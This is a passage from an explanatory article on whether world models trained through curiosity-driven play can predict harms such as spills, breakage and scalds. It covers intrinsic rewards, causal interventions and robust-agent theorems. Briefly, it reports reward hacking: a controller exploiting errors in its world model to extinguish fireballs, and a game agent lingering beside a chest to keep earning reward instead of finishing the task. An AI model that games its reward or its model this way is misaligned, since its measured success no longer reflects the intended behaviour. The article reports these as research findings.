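# Whether world models learned through play can predict the consequences people care about

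## What would it take for a model learned through play to foresee harm?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, usually given an action. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to compare actions before carrying any of them out. For example, a program can supply "push the cup left" and "push the cup right", get a predicted future for each, and pick one. A conventional physics simulator does a similar job using rules written by a programmer, whereas a world model learns its rules from data, so they have the same gaps as the data.

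Some world models learn from play, meaning interaction with the environment that serves no single fixed task and yields varied experience. For example, a robot arm might spend a week shoving blocks and cups around a table. By the end, its model may predict quite well where a shoved cup will come to rest. People care more about whether the cup breaks, spills or burns someone, and it is not obvious that a model that predicts the cup's position well can also predict burns.

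Researchers disagree about how much the term "world model" should cover. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li counts it among the "most overloaded terms in AI today". In the same article, Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a world-model company, defines it as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for an agent's whole internal representation of an environment, with its objects, rules and causal relations. LeCun's definition is more useful for thinking about harm, since a harm such as a burn can be a consequence of an action.

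The idea of a world model predates AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the nervous system models the outside world so that the organism can try out alternatives more easily than in reality, as shipbuilders did when they designed the Queen Mary with a model in a tank. He wrote that an organism with such a model can meet emergencies in a "fuller, safer, and more competent manner" (quoted in Williams, 2017). Safety was therefore part of the idea from the start, though it was the organism's own safety. Craik died at 31, before developing the idea in detail. Jürgen Schmidhuber built neural-network versions from 1990 onwards, and *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) presented the version that gave the current field its name.

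### How a world model makes a prediction

Ha and Schmidhuber's first test was a car-racing video game, and their system is simple enough to take apart. An encoder turns each frame of the game, 64 by 64 pixels in colour, into a list of 32 numbers. That list is the latent state: a compressed internal description of the situation, on which the model makes all its predictions. A predictor then takes the latent state together with an action and outputs the next latent state. Because its output depends on the action, researchers call such a predictor action-conditioned. Writing $o$ for the observation, $z$ for the latent state and $a$ for the action, one step looks like this:

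$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t)$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $F$ is the predictor, and the hat marks a state that is predicted rather than encoded from a real frame. Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor instead gives a probability distribution over next states, $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$, where $h_t$ is a running memory of earlier frames and actions.

To predict further ahead, the program feeds $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ back into $F$ with another action to get $\hat{z}_{t+2}$, and repeats. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. Errors in each prediction carry over into the next, so long rollouts tend to drift away from what would really happen.

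None of this uses human labels. The predictor learns from the gap between its prediction $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ and the actual $z_{t+1}$, which comes from the next frame of the recording. Learning by predicting hidden or future parts of the data is called self-supervised learning. A separate controller with 867 parameters drove the car, and only it had access to the game's score. Given only the current latent state, the controller averaged 632 points and wobbled off sharp corners. Adding the memory of the predictor, which had been trained without the score, raised the average to 906, enough to solve the game.

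Predicting in latent space also saves time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that the robot model V-JEPA 2-AC needs about 16 seconds of planning per action, compared with about four minutes when planning by generating pixels. The drawback is that people can't tell what a latent state contains just by looking at it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the internal state is a learned summary of past observations and actions, which need not match the physical state of the world.

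The parts are much the same in late 2026. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, stack several world models on top of one another, each predicting further ahead than the one below, and train the stack without rewards and without redrawing any pixels. In a simulated maze that a four-legged robot has to cross, three levels raised success from 18% to 73%. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a November planner for stacked models of this kind, reached up to 89% in the same maze environment. Balestriero (2026), in *LeWAM*, trains a single model both to predict and to propose actions, and reports 89.7% success on contact-rich tasks where earlier models of the type managed 28.6%. On the generative side, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced a system on 27 October that simulates explorable scenes, with sound, in real time. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, gives a limit of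 around a minute of continuous interaction and warns that object permanence can drift. (A mug that fades out of a rollout cannot land on anyone.)

### Watching, playing and working for a reward

World models differ in where their experience comes from, and it is easy to credit one kind of training with the results of another.

A model trained on video learns from frames that somebody else recorded, usually with no record of the actions behind them. According to Wang and colleagues, the first Genie learned controllable environments from unlabelled video. Such a model can learn from footage of far more kitchens than any robot will ever visit, but it has not moved any of the objects in them.

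When a model learns from acting without a task, its training data include the actions as well as their results, but no score. Ha and Schmidhuber collected 10,000 runs of the racing game in which the car's controls moved at random, recorded every action with its result, and trained the encoder and the predictor on the recording. This only just counts as play, because random steering reaches a limited range of situations. The two researchers expected it to fail in harder environments, where an agent can reach some parts only after it has learned to get around. They suggested adding curiosity rewards, which the agent earns by reaching situations that its model predicts badly. Children seem to explore in a more targeted way. Ying and colleagues draw on research in which infants' actions work as small experiments, producing observations that distinguish between rival explanations.

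Acting for a reward changes the data, because the agent spends more of its time where it can earn points. It can also change what the model learns. MuZero, a planning system that Wang and colleagues discuss, learns to predict rewards, values and good moves, but not to reproduce what it observes. Its training therefore doesn't require its latent state to keep information that has no effect on the score.

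Real systems mix these sources. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, also trained on DROID, a collection of recordings in which people steer robot arms by remote control. Training on these recordings falls between watching and playing, because they include the robot's actions but people chose those actions.

Whatever the source of its training data, a model will still output a prediction for a situation unlike any in that data, and the prediction will look no different from its others.

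### Three conditions for foreseeing harm

Suppose a robot is considering an action that would in fact hurt somebody. For the system to foresee this, three things have to hold:

1. The latent state contains the variables on which the harm depends.
2. The model predicts correctly how those variables change under the action in question.
3. Something recognises the predicted outcome as bad for someone.

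Ha and Schmidhuber's paper happens to illustrate all of them, even though harm to people was not its subject.

An encoder has to discard most of its input, and its training objective determines what it keeps. The encoder in Ha and Schmidhuber's World Models was trained to reconstruct each frame. It reproduced the brick patterns on the side walls in a game based on Doom, but in a racing game it lost road tiles that the car earned points for visiting. Zhang and colleagues train their encoders together with the predictors, so each level tends to keep what it can predict. In a four-room test, the upper levels gradually lost the position of a distractor that jumped about at random but kept the agent's position, though their object-manipulation data showed little of this effect. MuZero keeps what bears on reward. None of these objectives specifically preserves information about harm, and at least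 one seems liable to lose track of a small child who moves fast and unpredictably. Wang and colleagues distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency because two histories can call for the same reward prediction but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. Researchers can test whether the latent state contains such a variable by training a simple classifier to read it from the state, a method called probing.

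A world model can represent the right variables and still make wrong predictions. In the Doom game the player has to dodge fireballs, and Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside rollouts of the world model, whose randomness they could adjust. With very little randomness, the controller survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the rollouts but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 that random play achieves. The monsters in that version of the model never fired. In other early runs the model did produce fireballs, but the controller found ways of moving that extinguished them in mid-air. Their explanation is that a controller under optimisation will drift towards states far from the training data, where the model is wrong in the controller's favour. More randomness made these errors harder to exploit. At a better setting, the controller survived 918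 steps in the rollouts and 1,092 in the game, well above the 750 needed to pass.

An error in the latent state can also look like an error in prediction. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot approaching an obstacle that is no longer in view. If the latent state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, even though the predictor may have worked correctly on the state it was given.

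The model in the Doom experiment could recognize harm because the researchers also trained it to predict whether the player would die in the next frame. The game records each death, which provided the training examples. Without that output, the model could still have predicted that a fireball would reach the player, but nothing would have marked this event as different from a fireball hitting a wall. The general definition in Wang and colleagues includes this kind of information as a safety cost $c_t$, which the model may predict alongside the next state, but somebody has to define that cost. In robotics, it often comes from a safety classifier, which learns from labelled examples to classify a latent state as safe or unsafe.

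The ability to foresee harm is separate from any motive to avoid it. The Doom controller's objective was to stay alive as long as possible, but a controller rewarded for dying quickly could use the same encoder, predictor and death output. A system can therefore meet all the conditions for foreseeing harm and still cause it, because its objective gives the harm no weight. A system with a heavy penalty for hurting people can also hurt them, because the penalty applies to predicted harm and the model fails to predict it. This makes it hard to tell from behaviour whether a system can foresee harm, since it may cause harm it predicted or avoid harm for an unrelated reason, as when a robot spills nothing because it moves slowly.

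### A mug of coffee near the edge

In Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, Dai Qionghai, who chairs the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, gives a cup sliding off a table as an example of what is hardest for AI to learn. People, he says, can foresee the cup's path and the risk, and step in. In a harder case, the robot arm from the beginning, after its week of shoving blocks and cups, is about to push a mug of hot coffee towards the edge of a table, and a child is sitting on the floor beside the table. What could the week of play have taught the arm's model?

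Play could have taught the model that cups fall. Cups go over the edge again and again during play, the camera records it, and the result hardly varies. Video alone may be enough to teach this. In the same article, the AI researcher Zhu Jun says that internet footage supplies common sense, such as that cups do not float upwards. Play adds the link to the robot's own action, such as how far a push of a certain strength moves a mug of a certain weight. But a full mug is heavier than an empty one and its contents slosh, so if every cup in the play data was empty, a full one is out of distribution.

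A model could also learn to predict breakage through play, but a laboratory may well not provide the conditions it needs. Zhu lists whether a given force will shatter an object among the questions that require data from real robots, which is scarce. The robot would have to drop ceramic onto a hard floor more than once, with the floor in the camera's view. A model trained only on play with plastic cups might predict that a ceramic mug would bounce. Even a correct prediction that the mug will shatter does not show whether the result is harmful. At a recycling plant a broken mug is the intended result, while on a kitchen floor it is a loss and a hazard to bare feet. The physics may be identical in both places, so a model cannot learn the difference from object play alone.

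Heat is a different problem because the robot's sensors do not measure it. Fresh coffee and coffee that went cold an hour ago look nearly the same to an ordinary camera, apart perhaps from a little steam. The encoder cannot represent temperature in the latent state if its input lacks that information, so another month of pushing objects would not help. With a thermal camera or a temperature sensor in the gripper, the model could learn through play that coffee cools over time and warms whatever it wets, which is most of the physics needed to predict a scald.

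Play could not teach the model about pain, because blocks and cups do not feel any and the only way to get examples through play would be to hurt someone. Even if the model correctly predicted that a mug would tip, that the coffee would land on a child's forearm, and how much the skin would heat up, nothing in the prediction would mark this as an injury. With added video of people, the model could also predict that the child would scream, but the scream would be just another sound in the prediction, like the clatter of the mug.

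## How does play train a world model, and what does it leave out?

The robot arm in the coffee example played for a week, and its model could learn only from what happened during that time. If the arm had moved at random, most of the recording would show it waving about above the table. Researchers therefore usually give a playing agent an intrinsic reward, a score that the agent computes from the state of its own model, and train it to seek situations that score highly. This reward strongly influences which events reach the training data, and so which consequences the model can learn to predict.

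### How the loop runs

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built a system called Plan2Explore, whose loop later systems still use:

1. The agent acts at random for a few episodes and stores the recordings.
2. The world model trains on everything in the store. It predicts what follows each action, and the difference between prediction and recording updates its parameters.
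3. A policy, the component that picks actions, practises inside rollouts of the world model and learns which actions lead to a high intrinsic reward.
4. The agent carries out the policy's actions for real, adds the new recordings to the store and goes back to step 2.

A situation loses its reward as the model gets better at predicting it, so the policy moves on to others. The agent has no assigned task during play. Afterwards, a researcher can specify one, such as walking, and a new policy learns it inside the finished model. On simulated bodies that the agent saw only through a camera, the new policy performed nearly as well as an agent that had received the task reward from the start.

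The world model adds step 3. Earlier curiosity methods computed the reward only after the agent had reached a situation, when it was no longer new. Plan2Explore estimates the reward in advance, so the agent can seek out situations it has never been in.

### Three rewards, tried on a block, a toy and a screen

The oldest of the three rewards is prediction error, which Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace to a 1991 paper by Schmidhuber. Write $F_{\theta_t}$ for the predictor after $t$ updates. The agent earns the distance between the predicted next state and the real one:

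$$r^{\text{error}}_t = e(\theta_t) = \lVert F_{\theta_t}(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert$$

In a second paper that year, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress, meaning the fall in error that an update brings about:

$$r^{\text{progress}}_t = e(\theta_t) - e(\theta_{t+1})$$

The third reward needs several predictors. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained an ensemble of $K$ models on the agent's experience and rewarded the agent for going where their predictions differed. Plan2Explore uses five small predictors in this way. With $\mu_k$ for the prediction of model $k$ and $\bar\mu$ for the average prediction, the reward is the variance:

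$$r^{\text{disagreement}}_t = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mu_k(z_t,a_t) - \bar\mu\right)^2$$

Suppose a robot can play with a familiar block, a new toy or a screen that flashes black or white at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose its world model predicts one number between 0 and 1 for each. The number is how far the block or toy slides when pushed, or how bright the screen's next flash is.

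| | Familiar block | New toy | Random screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | 0.68 or 0.72 | 0.90 | 0 or 1 |
| Model's prediction | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Error now | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Error on the next try | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Predictions of three ensemble models | 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 |
| Reward for prediction error | 0.02 | 0.40 | **0.50** |
| Reward for learning progress | 0 | **0.10** | 0 |
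| Reward for disagreement | 0.0001 | **0.09** | 0.0001 |

If the reward is prediction error, the robot goes to the screen and stays there. The best guess about a coin toss is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the reward never falls. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, or the white-noise problem. With either of the other two rewards, the robot goes to the toy. Once the robot has practised enough, it can predict the toy as well as it predicts the block. Both rewards then drop to almost nothing, so the robot is free to look for something else.

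Disagreement fades on the screen because each ensemble model, trained to minimise squared error, ends up predicting the average flash, and they all arrive at the same average. Sekar and colleagues justify the reward as an approximation to information gain, the amount that the next latent state would reveal about the right model parameters $w$:

$$\text{gain}(z_t, a_t) = H(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) - H(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, w)$$

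Here $H$ measures uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about what comes next, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even with the right parameters. For a screen that the model has already learned is random, the two terms are equal, so watching it would not improve the model.

Both remedies are less clean in practice. The table compares errors on separate tries, but the progress formula takes both errors from the same try. After a white flash, an update might move the prediction from 0.50 to 0.55. The error on that flash then falls from 0.50 to 0.45, and the robot earns a reward of 0.05 even though it has learned nothing. Disagreement may also fail. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) argue in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* that when the behaviour to predict is complicated, the ensemble models may never converge on one answer, so the agent can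 still get stuck on noise. Their reward compares the current model with a slow-moving average of its past versions, which reduces the effect of chance on single tries.

### What noise does to learning

Experiments support the arithmetic. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a noisy television in a simulated maze. The television drastically slowed agents that were learning from prediction error, though some still learned to reach the goal consistently when given enough time.

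Bhaskara and Wang tested more rewards in a simpler setting, a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels. Each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average error on the left half, the only half it could learn to predict. A model that guesses mid-grey for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07.

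| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |

The agent that sought out prediction error had, in effect, learned nothing about the half it could have mastered. One-step progress did much better, but still worse than wandering at random. (Random movement is a strong rival here, since nothing in the grid blocks the way. It would probably do worse in a building with doors.)

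The winning reward comes from a neat piece of algebra. Suppose the agent earns a reward for every reduction in error over its whole history, and not only on its latest step. Added up over a run without discounting, nearly all the terms cancel, and each experience contributes its error at the time minus its error at the end of training:

$$r_t = e(\theta_t) - e(\theta_\infty)$$

The final error $e(\theta_\infty)$ is unknown during training, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. In the example, the toy would score about 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38, and the block and the screen would both score 0. Setting the final error to zero reduces the score to the prediction-error reward, which is right only in a world without noise.

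These fixes have a drawback when the goal is to foresee harm. Burda and colleagues point out that an event can look random just because the model is weak or its view is incomplete. Suppose the robot pours from mugs onto a bar of chocolate, and half of the mugs are hot. The chocolate melts half the time, and an ordinary camera gives little clue as to when, so the melting looks as random to the model as the flashing screen. The ensemble converges on "it melts half the time", its predictions stop improving, and the robot moves on to something it can learn. Bhaskara and Wang consider it an advantage that their critic steers the agent away from errors its particular model cannot reduce, since this saves effort. But the critic would also steer a robot without a temperature sensor away from the only objects on the table that have anything to do with heat.

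### The 2018 playroom

*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration that such rewards can produce something like play. The agent was a sphere with a camera, placed in a simulated room 10 metres square with one or two objects from a set of 16 shapes such as cones, cylinders and pyramids. It could move, turn, and push or twist any object that was in view and within two metres.

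The agent had two networks, a world model and a "self-model" that predicted how large the world model's error would be over the next several steps for any proposed action. The agent favoured the actions with the highest predicted error, so its reward was plain prediction error. The room contained no flashing screen, and the researchers did not resolve the noise problem.

Its behaviour changed in a regular order:

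- At first it mostly moved itself about, and the world model's error fell as it learned how its own movements changed the view.
- Then the error rose again, because the agent had turned to the objects, which are harder to predict. It came to have an object within reach in about 60% of frames, compared with less than 1% for an agent that moved at random.
- With two objects in the room and a self-model that looked 40 steps ahead, the agent gathered both objects and played with them together. With a self-model that looked only five steps ahead, this stage never appeared.

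Haber and colleagues then tested what the networks had learned, using an agent with the same world model but random behaviour as the comparison.

| Test | Random behaviour | Curious behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the force applied to an object | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| Working out the twist applied to an object | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| Error in locating an object in the image | 5.94 pixels | 4.36 pixels |
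| Recognising which of the 16 shapes is in view | 12.3% | 28.5% |
| The same, after training with two objects | 16.1% | 39.7% |

The gain in recognition stands out because nobody told the agent during play that there were different shapes. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

In the version behind the first two rows, the world model inferred an action from the images before and after it, rather than predicting the action's consequences. A second version did predict the next latent state, but its results were weaker. It had an object within reach in only 12.8% of frames and recognised 18.7% of shapes. So the experiment gives good evidence that curiosity leads an agent to objects and improves what it can tell about them, but weaker evidence that curiosity improves forecasts.

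The room also had nothing in it to hurt or break. A companion paper, *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), says future versions would need visible arms, a sense of touch and better physics.

### Play with outside guidance

Curious robots can spend a long time on things no person would find worth doing. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) ran Plan2Explore on a simulated robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball and a drawer. The robot mostly stretched its arm, because it could hold the arm out in many ways and each was slightly new.

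Their remedy uses a vision-language model, a system trained on images and text together. First, Plan2Explore collects a million steps of play. Next, GPT-4 looks at pairs of images from this play and says which is the more interesting, and a small network learns to give images a score that matches these choices. Finally, the robot plays again with a combined reward:

$$r_t = r^{\text{interest}}_t + \beta \, r^{\text{disagreement}}_t$$

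The weight $\beta$ is small while the scene is dull, so the robot first looks for something interesting. Once the robot finds something, $\beta$ rises, so the robot tries things whose outcome is uncertain. The world model also learns to predict the interest score, which lets the policy look for interesting situations inside rollouts. Over a million steps, the robot handled most of the objects more often than with Plan2Explore.

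The prompt defines "interesting" to include holding an object, pushing things, opening the drawer and making a stack, while an arm that is merely outstretched counts as less interesting. It does not mention damage or danger. The researchers also tried a version in which GPT-4 wrote its own description of what was worth exploring, and this worked about as well. The closest either version comes to mentioning harm is an item on GPT-4's list about moving the arm around the table without knocking over objects, which treats accidents as something to avoid rather than learn from.

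*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same world-model system. Curiosity rewards, which include prediction error, progress and disagreement, did best overall, and simple versions often matched elaborate ones. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools, the best agent played without a task for five million steps, then practised the real game for 500,000 and scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. The best agent's reward multiplied novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime.

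The same study also tested a simulated kitchen, with less success. After a million steps of play, one reward led to perfect performance on the microwave task. None of the 24 rewards solved the hinged cabinet task, and only one had any success with the bottom burner, at 20%. The policy may have caused these failures, so they don't prove that play never reached the burner. But a model that doesn't help a policy operate a burner is unlikely to be much use for predicting whether someone will get hurt by it.

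### Why dangerous events are missing from play

Keller and colleagues designed their system so that an intrinsic reward could affect the world model only by changing what experience the system collected. The reward can therefore influence only which of the events possible in the play area the model learns from.

Even among those, it does not select by importance. The formulas give an error of a given size the same reward wherever it occurs. If a mug slides two centimetres further than predicted, the reward is the same in the middle of the table as near the edge, where the extra distance may make it fall. Sancaktar and colleagues also average disagreement over many numbers in the latent state, which can hide small but serious details. One number in a hundred might represent whether a lid is on. If the ensemble disagrees strongly about that number, with a variance of 0.09, and agrees about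 the rest, the reward is only 0.0009.

These rewards can draw a robot towards accidents. Any of them would favour shattering a first mug, which is about as surprising as anything that can happen on a table. Sancaktar and colleagues warn that aimless exploration in the real world can cause damage. The danger is greater in driving. *InDRiVE* (2025) describes a driving agent that earns a reward for reaching situations where the predictions of its ensemble of models differ. Models trained on no examples of skidding will presumably differ in their predictions about it, so nobody would let a real car act on that reward in traffic.

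So researchers remove the danger beforehand, starting with the contents of the play area. The 2018 playroom had plain geometric shapes, and the simulated desk had blocks, buttons and a ball. Kim and colleagues did include spheres that stood in for living things and chased each other or played peekaboo. In seven of eight set-ups, their progress reward needed less experience than the alternatives. This suggests that a curious agent will attend to people if any are present. But their agent could only turn and look, so it could not hurt anyone.

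On a real robot, engineers may also limit force and speed, and add software that stops the arm before it hits something. The recordings then show the arm approaching obstacles many times and always stopping. A model trained on them is likely to predict that the arm will always stop in time. This prediction is accurate while the stopping software is running, but it could be badly wrong for a robot without it.

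Resets keep the later effects of an accident out of the training data. Haber and colleagues restarted their scene at random intervals of roughly 8,000 to 33,000 steps, and episodes at the simulated desk lasted 250 steps. In a laboratory, someone puts the fallen cup back and wipes the table, so the data may include the spill but not anyone slipping on it ten minutes later.

Ending an episode when an accident happens can even teach the agent to avoid accidents. Sancaktar and colleagues saw a harmless version of this in a dungeon game, where they gave one agent only the interest score, without disagreement. The agent often fetched the key and went to the locked chest, but then hovered there without opening it, because standing beside the chest with the key earned a high score at every step and opening the chest ended the episode. A playing robot has the same incentive if a breakage or a collision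 ends the run. It may learn to avoid these events before its model has seen enough of them to predict them, and to an observer this would look like caution.

### Can simulation and video fill the gap?

A robot can learn about accidents in simulation instead of causing them in the real world. It can drop a million simulated glasses, and researchers can remove the force limits, put a human figure in the room and let the curious agent explore without restriction. Rewarding the agent for seeking surprises is useful there, because it will find kinds of accident that nobody thought to stage.

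However, a simulator contains only the harms that somebody has programmed into it. The shapes in the 2018 playroom could collide, but the agent, however curious it was, could not have discovered a broken one if the software had no rule for breaking. Before a robot can learn about scalds in simulation, a programmer has to specify how heat flows from coffee to skin and the temperature at which skin burns. The robot can then learn through play which actions cause scalds. It is also uncertain how much of this learning carries over to real machines. Keller and colleagues leave to future work whether curious play in simulation helps a real robot adapt faster.

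Video shows real burns, falls and breakages, including many that no laboratory would stage, and nobody has to program the physics. But accidents are a small part of what cameras record. Haber and colleagues built an agent that could make things happen because they found most stretches of recorded video "boring", with little happening from one frame to the next. Ordinary footage also lacks the quantities that a robot would need. A clip of a child snatching a hand back from a pan does not record how hot the pan was or how hard the hand pressed on it.

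Keller and colleagues suggest combining the two sources with play. A curious agent would start from a model that has already learned from images and video, then adapt that knowledge by acting. They have not yet tried this, and they expect that starting this way might change which intrinsic reward works best.

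## Does acting on the world teach causes that watching cannot?

Keller and colleagues propose starting with a video-trained model and adapting it by acting. That plan makes most sense if acting supplies something the video lacks, most obviously knowledge of causes. Video shows which events occur together, but this may be because one causes the other or because something out of view causes both. An agent that can bring about the first event itself can test which explanation is right.

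### Sleeves on coffee cups

Picture a camera above a café counter. Every cup is opaque and has a lid, so the camera can't tell that half the drinks are hot and half are cold. The barista knows, and puts a cardboard sleeve on 90% of the hot cups and 10% of the cold ones. A hot cup burns the customer's fingers half the time without a sleeve and a tenth of the time with one. (These are clumsy customers, but the numbers are easy to work with.) Cold cups never burn anyone. Out of 1,000 cups:

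| | Cups | Burns |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, with sleeve | 450 | 45 |
| Hot, no sleeve | 50 | 25 |
| Cold, with sleeve | 50 | 0 |
| Cold, no sleeve | 450 | 0 |

The footage shows burns from 45 of the 500 cups with sleeves (9%) and 25 of the 500 without (5%). A model trained on it will learn that burns are more common with sleeves. That correlation is real and helps predict which customers will be burned, but a robot that used it to prevent burns would remove the sleeves.

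Now let the robot decide by tossing a coin which cups get sleeves. Half of the cups in each group are then hot, so burns occur on 5% of the cups with sleeves and 25% of those without. Setting a variable by acting on it, as the robot does here, is an intervention, and researchers mark it with the operator $do$. With $h$ for the temperature of the drink:

$$P(\text{burn} \mid \text{sleeve}) = \sum_h P(\text{burn} \mid \text{sleeve}, h)\,P(h \mid \text{sleeve}) = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.09$$

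$$P(\text{burn} \mid do(\text{sleeve})) = \sum_h P(\text{burn} \mid \text{sleeve}, h)\,P(h) = 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

The only difference is in the last factor. A sleeve is evidence that the drink is hot if the barista chose it, but not if the choice was made by coin flip.

Filming a million more cups would only make the 9% and the 5% more precise. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of students who spend the least time on problem sets and get the highest grades, because aptitude affects both. This doesn't mean that a struggling student would do better by working less. The paper argues that a learner facing a hidden common cause needs either expert knowledge about which causes are plausible or a different kind of data, such as data from interventions. In the café, a thermal camera would also work, because it would make the hidden cause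 visible.

A recorded action is not always an intervention in this sense. When a person steers a robot arm by remote control, they may know that a cup is hot and move it more gently. A model trained on the recording has the same problem as the camera above the counter. Play avoids this problem because the agent picks its actions at random or from information available to its own model, so no hidden fact about the cup influences the choice. But to learn the 25% figure from 500 cups through play, the robot would have to burn about 125 people.

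### What a capable agent must have learned

Researchers at Google DeepMind asked what an agent must know about causes if it performs well, rather than which data teach causes.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well things turned out. Its environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect, with every common cause included. Somebody then alters the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value or adding noise to it. The agent learns what has changed, but has to decide well without any retraining. The proof needs two further assumptions:

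- The agent's decision does not itself change anything in the environment that affects the utility, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk.
- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed, so a single fixed answer won't do.

If the agent decides optimally after every such alteration, then in almost all environments its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for everything that influences the utility. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, they still yield an approximate graph, though weak causal links may be missing and the errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

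The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. To keep utility high while the world changes, the agent has to take into account whatever influences utility directly, then whatever influences those things, and so on. The proof mixes alterations in different proportions, finds the mixtures at which the agent's decision changes, and uses them to work out the probabilities. In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on them, so making good decisions from the first day requires knowing how treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

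The first assumption rules out most of what robots do, since moving a mug changes the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result without this assumption, for agents whose actions affect their surroundings.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal rather than the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees its state completely, that its rules stay the same, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to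 another, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

So the agent's choices pin down the environment's probabilities more and more tightly as the agent manages longer goals or fails less often.

The recovery works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a push topples a certain block 30% of the time, and the robot can always stand the block up again. Its goal is either to raise its arm and then make ten pushes with at most $k$ topples, or to lower its arm and then make ten pushes with more than $k$ topples. The robot's first movement shows which bet it has taken. When $k=2$, the chance of more than two topples is 62%, so a perfect agent lowers the arm. When $k=3$, the chance of at most three topples is 65%, so it raises the arm. An observer can infer from this switch at three out of ten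 that the probability is near 0.3, without looking inside the agent.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents trained on random movement through an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

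### Harms that the theorems do not cover

Suppose the coffee robot scores a point for each full mug it puts on a tray. Spills lower the score by emptying mugs, so they are upstream of the utility. Because the robot's actions change its environment, the original 2024 theorem does not cover it, but Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension does. If the robot keeps scoring well in every kitchen, the extension implies that it has learned what causes spills. A scald comes after the spill and does not affect the score. The robot could make all the same choices without knowing anything about scalds, so its success is no reason to expect that it knows about them.

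The 2025 theorem has a similar gap. It guarantees only that the agent knows about changes its goals can specify. If the list of states describes only the positions of the arm and the mugs, the guarantee covers only positions. To extend it to scalds, someone would have to add burned skin to the states, and the agent would have to be competent at goals such as "no more than three scalds in ten pushes". The guarantee doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can make the same choices whatever the probabilities are.

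The guarantee is also weak for rare events. Suppose an agent can handle 201 sub-goals, enough for a hundred pushes, and has a failure rate $\delta$ of 0.1. For the block that topples 30% of the time, the error is at most about 0.05. For an accident that happens once in 1,000 pushes, the error can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times the accident's probability, so a model in which the accident never happens would satisfy the bound. To guarantee an error below a tenth of the true probability, the agent would have to handle goals with about 222,000 sub-goals.

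The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other also excludes much of what people mean by harm. The proof has the agent return repeatedly to the same state to repeat the action. The agent can do this after toppling a block, but not after shattering a mug that no one replaces or causing a permanent injury.

The theorems set a minimum on what an agent must know, so they don't prove that it will be ignorant of harm. A model trained to predict everything it sees may learn far more than its goals require, but the theorems give no reason to expect that it will.

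### People at a machine, and dominoes

The theorems are about agents that have already learned. Two experiments from 2026 compared ways of learning.

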